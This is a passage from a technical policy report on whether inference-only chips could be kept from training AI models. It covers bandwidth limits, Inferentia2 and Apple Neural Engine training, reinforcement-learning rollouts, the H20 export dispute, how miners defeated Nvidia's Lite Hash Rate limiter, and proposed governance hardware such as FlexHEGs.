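Covenant-72B's method would reduce the upload further, to about 60 MB per second, but it would increase the download. Each pod picks different weights to send, so every pod has to fetch the selections of all the others. With 128 pods, each would have to download about 7.6 GB per second, unless a server combined the selections first.

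A deliberate limit could be far lower than the speed of any ordinary link. At the 1 megabit per second that Scher and Thiergart derived for inference, a pod would need almost 19 days to send one 4-bit number for each of the 405 billion weights. Meta's whole run took about 72 days, which leaves time for three or four exchanges. Even at 2.4 MB per second, enough for the fastest of the DeepSeek systems described earlier, one exchange would take 23 hours, long enough for about 13,600 training steps. The original DiLoCo experiments went no further than 2,000 steps between exchanges. The tested methods therefore work over the slow links a data centre might have by accident, but not under a limit set close to what text inference needs.

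All these variants of data parallelism also require each pod to hold the whole model, because a pod can't calculate gradients for weights it doesn't have. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* points out that the participant with the least memory therefore limits the size of the model, and that the eight B200s Covenant requires cost about 50 dollars an hour in total. A large pod has enough memory for this. The training state of Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 6.5 TB at 16 bytes per weight, and 128 GPUs with 80 GB each have 10.2 TB.

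Owners of smaller pods can divide a model's layers among the pods, but the pods then have to send each other activations for every token. Compression helps here as well. According to Epoch AI, Pluralis trained an 8-billion-weight model with activations compressed to as little as a hundredth of their size. Larger models also suit this arrangement better, because doubling a model's width doubles the activations but quadruples the arithmetic, which leaves more time to send each activation.

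The traffic on each link grows with the number of pods in the chain, since every token passes through all of them. Ten pods of 128 GPUs each could train Llama 3.1 405B on about 210,000 tokens per second. At 33 KB per token, each link would have to carry 7 GB per second in each direction. If the hundredfold compression also worked at this size, it would reduce the traffic to 70 MB per second, which is still more than 500 times the limit of 1 megabit per second.

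## Inference hardware used in training today

An inference chip can contribute to training in two ways, and developers already use both. It can run the training step, or it can generate text used to train models on other chips.

### Amazon's Inferentia2

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, rents out servers with two families of its own AI chips, Inferentia for inference and Trainium for training. The second Inferentia and the first Trainium are nearly the same chip. AWS's *Inferentia2 Architecture* and *Trainium Architecture* give the same figures for arithmetic and memory. The servers differ more, as *Amazon EC2 Inf2 Architecture* and *Amazon EC2 Trn1/Trn1n Architecture* show.

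| | Inferentia2 | First Trainium |
|---|---|---|
| Cores | Two of the type NeuronCore-v2 | Two of the type NeuronCore-v2 |
| 16-bit operations per second | 190 trillion | 190 trillion |
| 32-bit operations per second | 47.5 trillion | 47.5 trillion |
| Memory | 32 GiB at 820 GiB/s | 32 GiB at 820 GiB/s |
| Chips in the largest server | 12 | 16 |
| Link speed per chip | 192 GiB/s | 384 or 768 GiB/s |

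AWS also joins Trainium servers into clusters of more than 100,000 chips, but describes no similar clusters for Inferentia2. It lists stochastic rounding as a feature of both chips.

In *Deep Learning Training on AWS Inferentia* (2023), Chaim Rand, who writes about machine-learning performance, tested whether the Inferentia2 inference chip could train. Rand ran the same program on Inferentia2 and Trainium servers, training a Vision Transformer, a network that classifies images, in BF16. The Trainium servers were faster, but Inferentia2 gave about 39 percent more training per dollar on the smallest servers, which have one chip each, and its advantage was larger on bigger servers. Rand warned that some models might train on Trainium but fail on Inferentia2. AWS's software also could not yet train convolutional networks, an older type of image network.

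In a follow-up, *AI Model Optimization on AWS Inferentia and Trainium*, Rand used software from late 2024 and raised the training speed of one Inferentia2 chip from 252 to 1,093 images per second by changing only software settings. Most of the gain came from storing all numbers in BF16 and sending the chip ten batches at a time. Rand's model, the default size in a popular software library, has about 86 million weights and turns each image into 197 tokens. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so the chip performed about 110 trillion operations per second, or 58 percent of its 16-bit peak. Meta got about 40 percent from its GPUs when it trained Llama 3.1 405B, although its far larger run also had to move data between thousands of chips.

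Rand used random images in both tests, so they measured speed, not how well a model would learn. Still, there is no obvious reason for a model to learn worse on Inferentia2 than on a training chip with the same cores. Rand also didn't have to bypass a lock, since AWS (2024) lists Inferentia2 servers among those its software supports for training. A full server has enough memory for the training state of a model with about 25 billion weights, not counting activations. The main drawback in a larger run would be the network between servers.

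AWS has since largely stopped separating training chips from inference chips, and now sells Trainium for both jobs. Its hardware guide lists three generations of Trainium but only two of Inferentia. Constellation Research's *AWS launches AI factory service, Trainium 3 with Trainium 4 on deck* reports that customers were using Trainium heavily for inference by late 2025. In June 2026, AWS announced in *Torch/XLA support for Inference on Inf2 and Trn1 instances* that one common way of running models on Inferentia2 would get only critical fixes from then on.

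AWS's latest product for fast inference, Trainium3SR, combines a training chip, the Trainium3, with a new chip based on SRAM, according to PR Newswire's *亚马逊发布更快的AI推理芯片Trainium3SR*. Dotson (2026) covered its launch in December in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*.

### Apple's Neural Engine

Apple's Neural Engine is a harder test, because Apple did not build it around a training core. It is a matrix processor included in every iPhone chip since 2017 and every Apple-designed Mac chip since 2020. Apple does not publish its instruction set, and apps can use it only through Apple's Core ML framework. When an app fine-tunes a model through Core ML, the backward pass runs on the GPU or the main processor.

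In early 2026, a programmer known as maderix got around this with *ANE Training*, which trains networks on the engine through Apple's private, undocumented interfaces. According to maderix, the project is a weekend research hack, not a production tool. One obstacle, described in *Orion* (2026), is that Apple's compiler builds the weights into the finished program, so a simple training loop has to recompile it after every update.

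Bryngelson (2026), in *Apple Neural Engine*, avoids this by treating the weights as an input, like the data. The forward pass reads them from memory, and the update writes the new values back to the same place. Adam's running averages stay on the engine in the same way. Bryngelson also uses this method during inference to keep a language model's KV cache on the engine between tokens.

The engine has no operation for the backward pass, so Bryngelson built the backward pass from forward operations. Most gradients need only multiplications, sums and transposes, which the engine supports. It has no direct equivalent for the weight gradient of a convolution, so the program cuts the input into overlapping patches and performs an ordinary matrix multiplication. The results, including the derivative of softmax, matched the exact formulas to within 16-bit rounding. Softmax is the function that might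 be hard to reverse on a chip such as Etched's Sohu. A fixed softmax circuit is therefore an obstacle only if the owner can't use any simple arithmetic beside it.

Bryngelson used Apple's M1 and M5 chips to train a small network to recognise handwritten digits. Its accuracy rose from 8.5 to 90.8 percent after 300 steps on the M1, and reached 90.7 percent on the M5. On the M1 and M2, one operation overflows when values exceed 4,094, which can corrupt gradients in some networks, but a program can check for this beforehand.

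Transformers also train this way, according to Bryngelson, but the experiment with digits was tiny and the engine was no faster than the processors next to it. Starting a job takes at least 0.23 milliseconds on the M1, which matters more than the arithmetic for such a small network. The missing backward operation made training harder, mostly by adding programming work for Bryngelson, but did not prevent it. Apple's closed software is also a weak barrier. Operating-system updates can break the private route, but Apple did not design the engine to withstand someone determined to train on it.

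### How much of reinforcement learning is inference

Inference chips can generate rollouts for reinforcement learning without modification. Generating rollouts takes only about a quarter of the arithmetic in reinforcement learning if each rollout is used once, but it usually takes a much larger share of the time because decoding is slow.

*History Rhymes* (2025) measured this for models trained on mathematics and programming. *SortedRL* (2026) gives a figure for computing resources as a whole. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour and colleagues, 2026) timed the first 60 steps of training Qwen3-32B on 16 Huawei Ascend 910B chips. The prompts and answers were as long as those in real traffic from Microsoft's cloud.

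*Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) compares methods that generate different numbers of rollouts but learn from the same number, using Qwen3-14B on 64 H200 GPUs. DAPO, which discards groups of rollouts that all succeeded or all failed, generated three times as many rollouts as the standard method, GRPO, and took 1.83 times as long per step. If the time for learning stays the same and the time for rollouts triples, rollouts take about 42 percent of a GRPO step and 68 percent of a DAPO step. By the same calculation, a third method that generated 1.5 times as many rollouts as GRPO should take 1.21 times as long per step, which matches the ratio in the paper.

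| Measurement | Share taken by rollouts |
|---|---|
| *History Rhymes*, answers of up to 16,000 tokens | 84 percent of time (programming), 91 percent (mathematics) |
| *History Rhymes*, answers of up to 32,000 tokens or more | Over 95 percent of time |
| *SortedRL*, answers of up to 16,000 tokens | Up to 70 percent of computing resources |
| Gholipour and colleagues, ordinary traffic | 49 percent of time |
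| Gholipour and colleagues, longer reasoning | 58 percent of time |
| *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts*, GRPO | About 42 percent of time (calculated) |
| *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts*, DAPO | About 68 percent of time (calculated) |

The highest shares include a lot of waiting. In *History Rhymes*, the first GPU to finish its answers stood idle for about 76 percent of the rollout phase, because learning could not begin until the longest answer was complete. Better scheduling would reduce the share, but longer answers increase it, and models that work as agents write very long answers.

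Generating rollouts may take a large share of the compute for reinforcement learning but a small share of the compute for training as a whole. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists about 53,000 GPU-hours for a model for Indian languages, of which reinforcement learning took only 763, or 1.4 percent. Further pretraining of an existing model took about 35,000 hours and ordinary fine-tuning about 17,000. Chips that could only generate rollouts would save a developer like this one very few GPU-hours. The total excludes failed runs. It also excludes the inference that the developers used to translate training data, so inference played a larger part than these figures suggest.

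### Synthetic data and distillation

Translation is one example of synthetic data, which is text that a model writes to train another model or a later version of itself. In distillation, a smaller model (the student) learns to imitate a larger one (the teacher). The simplest way is to train the student on the teacher's answers.

Generating these answers can take more computation than training on them. A teacher model with 70 billion weights needs about 140 billion operations to generate a token, and a student model with 8 billion weights needs about 48 billion to train on it. Inference is then about three quarters of the arithmetic, or about half if the student trains on every text three times. Developers who discard the weaker answers need more inference, because they have to generate more answers and may use another model to sort them.

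A teacher model can stay fixed while it generates synthetic data, unlike a model in reinforcement learning, so even a chip with its weights in mask ROM can run one. At 17,000 tokens per second, one Taalas HC1 chip could generate about 540 billion tokens a year, and 28 could generate 15 trillion, the number on which Meta trained Llama 3. Text from a model with only 8 billion weights would be poor training data for a frontier model, but the calculation would be the same for a chip with a better model on it.

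Slow links between pods would not prevent this either, because the output is text. A pod running Llama 3.1 405B at the speed Scher and Thiergart estimated could send about 250 billion tokens a year without reaching their limit of 1 megabit (125 KB) per second. The limit would block only distillation in which the student model learns from the probability the teacher gave to every possible next token, because each token of text would then require 256 KB (a vocabulary of 128,000 at two bytes per probability).

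### The argument over Nvidia's H20

Nvidia's H20, a GPU for the Chinese market that performs arithmetic slowly but has fast memory, became the subject of a policy dispute over whether supplying a country with inference chips also helps it with training. In April 2025, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, urged the US government to stop exports of the H20. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s, which IFP estimated at about 1.3 million chips.

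IFP argued that export rules were written when inference mattered little for developing frontier models. It said that developers now use inference to generate synthetic data and rollouts, and that the H20 was about 20 percent faster at inference than the H100, which Nvidia was not allowed to sell to China. IFP also believed that Tencent had trained a large model, Hunyuan-Large, on H20s, because Tencent's published code mentions the chip, though only in instructions for fine-tuning.

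One objection is that the H20 is a poor chip for training, and IFP conceded that the H100 is much better for pretraining. *AReaL-Hex* (2025) found that even five times as many H20s trained more slowly than Nvidia's H800s, an earlier chip for China. Reinforcement learning was also a small share of the training for the Indian-language model, which suggests that good rollout chips don't replace good pretraining chips.

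This reply is weaker against an order of this size. The H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40 percent of that speed, 1.3 million H20s could do the arithmetic for training Llama 3.1 405B in less than six days, if their owners could connect them all. A tenth of them would take about two months, less time than Meta took. According to IFP, Nvidia disclosed soon afterwards that the government had told it the exports broke a rule on supercomputers in China.

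*AReaL-Hex* also provides the best evidence that the H20 helps with training even if it never runs a backward pass. Its cluster had 24 H20s generating rollouts and 24 H800s training on them. A chip that couldn't run a backward pass could have done the H20s' part just as well. For the same money, H20s generated 2.72 times as many tokens as H800s, and H800s trained on 3.12 times as many as H20s. If a step costs $1 for rollouts on H20s and $1 for training on H800s, the same step would cost $3.72 on H800s alone and $4.12 on H20s alone. In this example, adding H20s to the H800s cuts the cost of reinforcement learning almost in half.

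### How many inference chips for each training chip

A chip that can't calculate updates can thus do much of the work of training if its owner also has some chips that can. The best ratio of the two kinds is one where neither group waits for the other. *CTRL* (2026) tested this on single GPUs that divide their capacity between generating and learning. Giving learning more capacity sped it up but slowed generation, and the GPUs did the most work near the split at which both took equally long.

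With separate chips, the same balance gives

inference chips per training chip = k · L / G

where k is the number of tokens generated for each token used in learning, L is the number of tokens per second from which one training chip can learn, and G is the number that one inference chip can generate.

In pretraining Llama 3.1 405B, each of Meta's GPUs processed about 165 tokens per second. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the same kind of GPU generates about 62 tokens per second with this model. If training uses every generated token once, the owner needs about 2.6 inference GPUs for each training GPU, and inference would occupy 73 percent of the chips. If the method discards two thirds of its rollouts, as DAPO did in the comparison above, the owner needs almost eight, and inference would occupy 89 percent. With newer GPUs that generate 224 tokens per second, the ratios of inference to training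 GPUs fall to 0.7 and 2.2. Longer answers raise the ratios because their KV caches are larger.

A strict limit on incoming data would delay the new weights that inference chips need in reinforcement learning, though the chips can keep working with slightly outdated weights for a while. At 1 megabit per second, sending a complete 70-billion-weight model in 16 bits would take 13 days. Sending only the weights that changed could reduce this to a few hours. A rank-16 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B, at 84 MB, would take 11 minutes. For comparison, *SortedRL* reports that generating the rollouts for one step typically takes 15 to 20 minutes with a 32-billion-weight model.

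Adapters would let a chip with fixed weights take part in reinforcement learning. A GPU that performs 400 trillion operations per second can train an adapter for Llama 3.1 8B on roughly 12,500 tokens per second. If the HC1's owner can load each new version of the adapter into the chip's SRAM, three HC1s could generate enough rollouts to supply four such GPUs.

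## Commercial chips limited on purpose

Amazon and Apple did little to stop their customers from training on inference hardware, but Nvidia has repeatedly sold capable chips on which it deliberately limited one use, usually to steer a group of customers towards other products. Many of those customers had good reason to get around the limits, so how far they succeeded helps show how well a similar limit on training might work.

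### A limit on mining Ethereum

Until September 2022, anyone with a suitable graphics card could earn the cryptocurrency Ethereum by mining. The card guessed numbers until one produced a result below a threshold, and the number of guesses per second was its hash rate. By early 2021 mining was so profitable that miners were buying up the cards gamers wanted. Nvidia responded by announcing that its new RTX 3060 would mine Ethereum at about half its normal hash rate. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) presented the limit as a way to get the cards to gamers, and introduced a separate line of cards for miners, called CMP, that had no display outputs.

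Nvidia also had a commercial motive. Smith (2021) points out in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080* that mining cards sold for higher prices and would not flood the second-hand market for gaming cards if mining collapsed, as it had in 2018.

The limiter depended on recognising the workload. The driver, the program through which a computer controls its graphics card, checked for features of Ethereum's mining algorithm and slowed the card when it found them. *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (Xing, 2025) describes the algorithm's unusual design, in which each guess involves 64 reads from a table of about 4 GB and each result determines where to read next. At 128 bytes per read, a guess takes 8,192 bytes. Nvidia's CMP 170HX mining card can read 1,493 GB per second, enough for 182 million guesses per second. Its listed hash rate is 164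 million per second, so memory bandwidth accounts for nearly all of its mining speed.

Smith thought this pattern of almost entirely random reads was easy to tell apart from games and other computing. Language model decoding is also limited by memory bandwidth, but it mostly reads the weights in long, predictable runs.

An Nvidia spokesman said a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware would prevent anyone from removing the limiter, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060*.

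### How the limiter failed

In March 2021, within three weeks of the card's launch, Nvidia released a test driver containing internal development code that lifted the mining limit in some configurations. The card accepted the driver because it checked only for Nvidia's digital signature. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, explains that the driver also had no expiry date, so miners could keep using and sharing it after Nvidia withdrew it. The driver's effect was limited because it worked only on Windows, while large mining operations preferred Linux, and because some of its other checks for mining still worked.

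In May 2021 Nvidia restored the limit in a new driver, according to Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*. It also started making RTX 3060s with firmware that refused older drivers, but this did not affect cards it had already sold. It extended the limiter, under the name Lite Hash Rate, to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. It left out the most expensive card, the RTX 3090, which was less popular with miners.

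Miners then defeated the limiter in stages. TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021) reported on 15 August that a new version of a mining program had raised mining speed from 50 percent of normal to 68 to 70 percent. On 7 May 2022 the mining company NiceHash announced software that removed the limit completely on some cards, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022). TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* adds that outside testers confirmed the result and that the software unlocked every limited card except the RTX 3050 and a 12 GB version of the RTX 3080.

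Those two cards had a third version of the limiter. NiceHash soon got them to 90 percent of full speed, as Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* reported. By the end of the month, Vortez's *NVIDIA's RTX 30-Series Anti-Crypto Efforts Now Almost Totally Undermined* listed all three versions as partly or fully defeated.

Nobody fully removed the limiter until about a year after Nvidia repaired it, but its effect had shrunk long before that. At 50 percent of normal speed, a miner needs twice as many cards for the same output. At 70 percent, the miner needs 1.43 times as many, and at 90 percent, 1.11 times as many, an added cost well within what Scher and Thiergart thought a cheating state could afford.

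In October 2022 Nvidia removed the limiter in a new driver without mentioning it in the release notes. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) relied on a user whose card began mining twice as fast, and KitGuru's *Nvidia removes Lite Hash Rate limiter with its latest graphics driver* reported the same change for Linux. The limiter no longer had a purpose, because Ethereum had stopped using mining a month earlier. TechPowerUp judged that the limiter had failed to relieve the shortage, and that prices fell only when cryptocurrencies crashed and Ethereum mining ended.

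### Half speed for 32-bit sums

Nvidia's GeForce gaming cards have another limit, which does not depend on recognising the workload. Their matrix units multiply 16-bit numbers at full speed when they add up the products in 16 bits, but at half speed when they add them up in 32 bits. Training needs this 32-bit accumulation more than inference does. For the RTX 4090, Nvidia's white paper gives 330.3 trillion operations per second with 16-bit accumulation and 165.2 trillion with 32-bit. BF16, the usual format for training, is available only with 32-bit accumulation, so it always runs at the lower speed.

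The chip can run faster than the GeForce limit allows. The RTX 6000 Ada, a professional card, contains the same type of chip with slightly more cores active, and Nvidia lists it at 364.2 trillion operations per second with either kind of accumulation. The GeForce limit is therefore a lock by the definitions used here, although Nvidia doesn't explain whether firmware, a fuse or something else enforces it. Nvidia probably set the limit to protect sales of its professional cards.

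The same halving appears in Nvidia's specifications for GeForce cards from the RTX 2080 Ti (2018) to the RTX 5090 (2025), so the company has kept the limit through four generations. Nvidia rates the RTX 5090 at 419 trillion operations per second with 16-bit accumulation and 209.5 trillion with 32-bit accumulation.

Training on a GeForce card takes at most twice as long as it would without the limit, and usually less, because the limit slows only the matrix multiplications. If these would take 70 percent of a training step at full speed, halving their speed makes the whole step 1.7 times as long. Even with the limit, an RTX 4090 is nearly as fast at 16-bit arithmetic as Amazon's Inferentia2.

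An owner could also avoid part of the penalty without breaking the lock by using DeepSeek's method of keeping sums short and combining them elsewhere, which would let the matrix units use their fast mode. If an RTX 4090 passed on a partial result after every 128 products, the additions would use about 3 percent of the capacity of its ordinary 32-bit units. But 16-bit totals hold fewer digits than the 14-bit sums on DeepSeek's chips, so the owner might need shorter sums. Passing on a result after every 16 products would use about a quarter of that capacity. These figures leave out the time for moving the results, so a real program would gain less.

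The RTX 5090's 4-bit format offers another way around the limit. The chip multiplies 4-bit numbers with 32-bit accumulation at 1,676 trillion operations per second, eight times its speed for BF16. That is also twice its fastest 8-bit speed, the usual gain from halving the number of bits, so the limit apparently doesn't apply to the 4-bit format. If an owner followed Nvidia's recipe for 4-bit training and kept 16 percent of the large multiplications in BF16, the limit would increase the total time for large multiplications by about 43 percent, leaving aside attention, compared with 100 percent if they were all in BF16. A limit on one number format can therefore become much less effective when developers learn to train in another.

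### A mining card with weak arithmetic

Nvidia's CMP 170HX, the mining card in the earlier example, comes closer to an inference-only chip than any gaming card, though Nvidia didn't design it as one. It uses the same type of chip as the A100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU, but has 70 active processor blocks where the A100 has 108. Mining needs little besides fast memory, so Nvidia kept nearly all of the A100's memory bandwidth and cut back the rest. The card has 8 GB of memory instead of 40 or 80, and its connection to the host carries only about 1 GB per second.

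Nvidia also limited the card's arithmetic. Xing measured 32-bit speed at 0.39 trillion operations per second, about 1/32 of the theoretical speed of the active circuits. Users found that some ways of doing the same calculations avoided the limit, and with modified software Xing reached 6.2 trillion, half the theoretical speed. Nvidia had cut back 64-bit arithmetic too, and Xing knew of no way to restore it.

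For AI, the matrix units matter more than either. An A100 uses them to perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so a card with 70 of its 108 blocks should perform about 202 trillion. Xing suspects that software cannot use these units on the CMP 170HX. The card's ordinary units can perform about 50 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but PyTorch, the most common software for training, reached only 6.3 trillion on them. If so, training on this card would be about 32 times slower than on a comparable piece of an A100 with standard software, and about four times slower with specially written programs.

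The effect on inference was smaller but considerable. Xing ran a model with 1.5 billion weights in several number formats and compared its speed with an A100's, scaled down to match the smaller card. Decode ran at 39 to 78 percent of the expected speed, and prefill, which needs more arithmetic, ran at only 14 to 45 percent even with the modified software. A lock on general arithmetic can therefore severely hinder training, but it also slows prefill, the phase of inference that most resembles training.

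### Missing connectors and slower links

Nvidia has also limited the connections between its cards. The RTX 3090 had a connector for NVLink, Nvidia's fast direct link between GPUs, but its successor, the RTX 4090, does not. Because the connector is physically missing, software can't restore the link, and data moving between RTX 4090s has to go over PCI Express.

The missing connector slows training only slightly if the whole training state fits on each card. For a model with a billion weights, the state takes up 16 of the RTX 4090's 24 GB, and the 16-bit gradients take up 2 GB. In a common method of combining gradients, each card sends about twice that amount, or 4 GB, which takes an eighth of a second at 32 GB per second. The arithmetic for 100,000 tokens takes about nine seconds at 40 percent of the card's peak speed, so the exchange would add less than 2 percent even if the card could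 not compute at the same time. A larger model is harder to train because the owner has to divide it among cards, which multiplies the traffic, though Pluralis trained one even over the internet. The missing connector also slows inference with a divided model.

For the Chinese market, Nvidia made the A800 and H800 with slower links than the A100 and H100, until the United States banned these versions too in October 2023. The H800's NVLink carries 400 GB per second instead of the H100's 900, but DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on it.

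### Which limits held

| Limit | Type | What happened | Penalty for ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lite Hash Rate | Lock that must recognise a workload | Partly defeated in August 2021, fully on most cards in May 2022 | None on most cards |
| 32-bit arithmetic on the CMP 170HX | Lock on a general function | Users restored half the speed | Twofold |
| 32-bit accumulation on GeForce cards | Lock on a general function | Still in Nvidia's specifications in 2025 | Up to twofold for multiplications |
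| No NVLink on the RTX 4090 | Part left out | Owners use PCI Express | Small for small models, larger for divided ones |
| Slower links on the H800 | Reduced link speed | DeepSeek trained a frontier-scale model | Moderate, plus extra engineering |

The limiter that had to recognise mining failed most completely. A lock that detects a forbidden use appeals to sellers because it leaves every other use alone, but it works only if software cannot disguise the forbidden one. Disguise does not help against a lock on a general function, so the chip's owner has to find a flaw in the lock or another way to do the calculation. However, this kind of lock also restricts permitted uses that need the function. Leaving out a part is the hardest limit to reverse, but the owner may be able to do the same work with the remaining parts.

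### Miners, gamers and states

Recognising training would be harder than recognising Ethereum mining. Miners had to compute exactly the function the network prescribed, or their results were worthless. Someone training a model can change the optimizer, the number format, the batch size or the whole method and still get a useful model, in some cases using only forward passes. A detector strict enough to catch every variant would probably slow down a lot of ordinary inference.

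The mining limiter is also a less direct precedent for limiting training because one card could mine profitably by itself, whereas pretraining a large model takes thousands of chips that exchange data. A limit on training could therefore rely on this traffic as well as on what happens inside each chip.

States also have far greater resources than miners, who needed only a new version of their mining software to defeat Lite Hash Rate. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the American security think tank CNAS, warns that commercial chip locks are not usually designed to resist a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware. Some companies will even rebuild the hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) cites a report that Chinese factories dismantled RTX 4090s and turned them into cards better suited to AI servers.

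However, a chip maker could build a better limiter than Nvidia's. Its worst failure came from a driver that the first cards could not reject after Nvidia withdrew it. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, lists protection against such rollbacks among the features that a firmware lock on AI chips would need, and public documents suggest that Nvidia's H100 already has it. Petrie concedes that physical attacks would remain possible, but expects them to require expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. By contrast, a software bypass like NiceHash's costs almost nothing to copy to another card.

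Miners also announced their successes to attract customers for their software, so Nvidia could respond with new drivers and new versions of the limiter. A state that found a way around a lock on training would have good reason to keep it secret, and the other parties to an agreement might keep trusting the lock for years.

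## Proposals for chips that run models but cannot train them

Nvidia limited its cards mainly to protect its sales. Researchers who work on AI agreements have instead proposed limits to let a country run AI models without letting it train large new ones. Scher and Thiergart collected many of these proposals, rated the feasibility of each as high, medium or low, and estimated how many years of development each would need. They assumed that the country under the limit would be rich, skilled and possibly willing to cheat.

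| Proposal | Feasibility | Development | What would enforce it | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips made only for inference | Medium | 1–4 years | The chip's circuits | Cost penalty or missing capability, depending on the design |
| Ordinary chips converted to inference only | Medium | 2–5 years | Firmware and expiring licences | Lock |
| Chips that run only approved programs | Medium | 2–5 years | A check of each program | Lock |
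| Chips that refuse the backward pass | Low | 2–15 years | Control over all AI software | Lock |
| Fast links only to a fixed set of chips | Medium | 3–5 years | The chip's connections | Cost penalty |
| Slow links between pods | High | 1–2 years | Network equipment, inspections and cameras | Cost penalty |

The grades in the last column are based on what each barrier would do to the chip, and do not come from Scher and Thiergart. All six barriers would make training difficult, whereas monitoring leaves chips able to train and checks afterwards what they have done. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, for example, proposes monitoring with network taps.

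### Building chips only for inference

Scher and Thiergart suggest starting from chips that companies already design for inference, such as Groq's, Amazon's Inferentia and Etched's Sohu. They doubt that all of these are bad enough at training, and cite Rand's success in training on Inferentia. They think some existing chips might already be unsuitable for training because the order of their operations is inflexible. Designers would have to make the others inefficient at training on purpose, in a way that could withstand a serious effort to overcome it.

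Scher and Thiergart wrote this in 2024, before Taalas released the HC1, which cannot be used for pretraining because its weights are fixed. The HC1 is roughly the kind of chip they estimated would take one to four years to develop, though it is built for a small model and supports adapters. Most other new inference chips, such as Google's TPU 8i, have moved away from this kind of design.

Other countries would also need to know that the factory had built the approved design. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors examine the design and then test a small random sample of finished chips. They rate the feasibility of this as medium. If one chip in a hundred differed from the design, testing 300 would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. Scher and Thiergart think it would be easier to place inspectors and cameras in the factories, and that this could start within a year.

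Inference-only chips would not stop existing chips from training models. Scher and Thiergart put the number of high-performance AI chips in the world in the low millions in 2024, nearly all of them able to train. An agreement would have to retire these chips, supervise them, or convert them.

### Converting ordinary chips

The maker of an ordinary GPU would convert it by installing firmware that allows only inference. Scher and Thiergart would probably combine this with operating licences. A licence is a signed permission that expires after a certain time or number of operations, and the chip then stops working until it receives a new one. Whoever signs the licences could refuse to renew them if the chip's owner broke the agreement. The chip needs no internet connection, because someone can bring the licence on a drive.

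Converting existing chips to run models but not train them would be quick if the chips were secure enough, but Scher and Thiergart think licences on current chips are very unlikely to withstand a state's attempts to break them. Cameras and seals might make up for some of this weakness. Otherwise, manufacturers would have to build stronger security into new chips, and conversion would lose its main advantage, which is that it works on existing chips.

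The firmware also needs a rule for distinguishing training from inference. One option, blocking the backward pass, has the lowest rating in the table. Scher and Thiergart say it may be impossible, and that it would at least require replacing the whole AI software stack with approved libraries and preventing developers from writing code outside them. The chip would have to distinguish calculating a weight gradient from calculating attention, even though both use the same kind of multiplication. Nvidia's mining limiter failed at a far easier task. Even a perfect block would not stop the kinds of training that use only forward passes.

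An allow list would restrict a chip to approved programs. An international authority would approve a particular program for a particular job, such as running Llama 70B on one of Nvidia's DGX H100 servers. The chip would only have to check that a program was the approved one, which is much easier than working out what an unknown program does. But owners would need permission for every new model and every software improvement, and the authority might need to see a good deal of code that companies keep secret.

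Scher and Thiergart also mention a looser rule that would let chips train, but only in groups of 16 or fewer. At the speed Meta achieved, 16 GPUs would need about 31 years to pretrain Llama 3 70B, but could fine-tune it on 10 billion tokens in about eight days. This rule would suit an agreement that allowed countries to adapt models but not to create large new ones. Enforcing it, however, would require each chip to detect how many others were working on the same job.

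### A second processor as guard

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would use a separate, secure processor to enforce rules on the AI chip. The processor would sit beside the chip in an enclosure that detects tampering, and it could observe the chip's work and stop it. If someone broke the enclosure, the device would disable itself. Signed updates could change the rules later, so the parties to an agreement wouldn't have to settle every rule before the hardware is made.

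Scher and Thiergart estimate that FlexHEGs would take two to five years to develop. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Ansari (2026) is less optimistic. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari places on-chip metering, including FlexHEG designs, in the second-lowest of four readiness categories, which is for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype.

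Ansari compares three ways to build such a meter, which would count a chip's operations and stop it at a limit.

| Design | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip | Many blocks do the same job | Each block is physically exposed |
| One guard processor in an enclosure (FlexHEG) | Easier to protect | A single point of failure, with an unknown effect on speed |
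| Counters that chips such as the H100 already have | Cheapest | Their makers intended them for debugging, not for security |

The small blocks would take up little space. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would add at most 400 million to the 80 billion in an H100, or half a percent.

Counting operations doesn't distinguish training from inference, though. Pretraining Llama 3 70B takes as many operations as using it to generate roughly 45 billion thousand-token answers, and a large country might well want that many. An allowance large enough for that inference would also cover the training run. The guard processor would have to enforce something more specific, such as an allow list or a restriction on which chips can exchange data.

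This design counts as a lock because the AI chip behind it can still train, but the enclosure makes it a much better lock than a driver or ordinary firmware. Ansari argues that such hardware should show evidence of tampering, as in International Atomic Energy Agency inspections, and need not be tamper-proof. That standard suits pretraining better than fine-tuning. Pretraining a large model takes months, which gives other countries time to respond to a broken seal, while fine-tuning can finish in hours.

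Time is the larger problem. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. If development began at the end of 2026, the mechanisms would become widespread sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari warns that chip manufacturing may have spread to more places by then, which would make it harder to get every manufacturer to take part.

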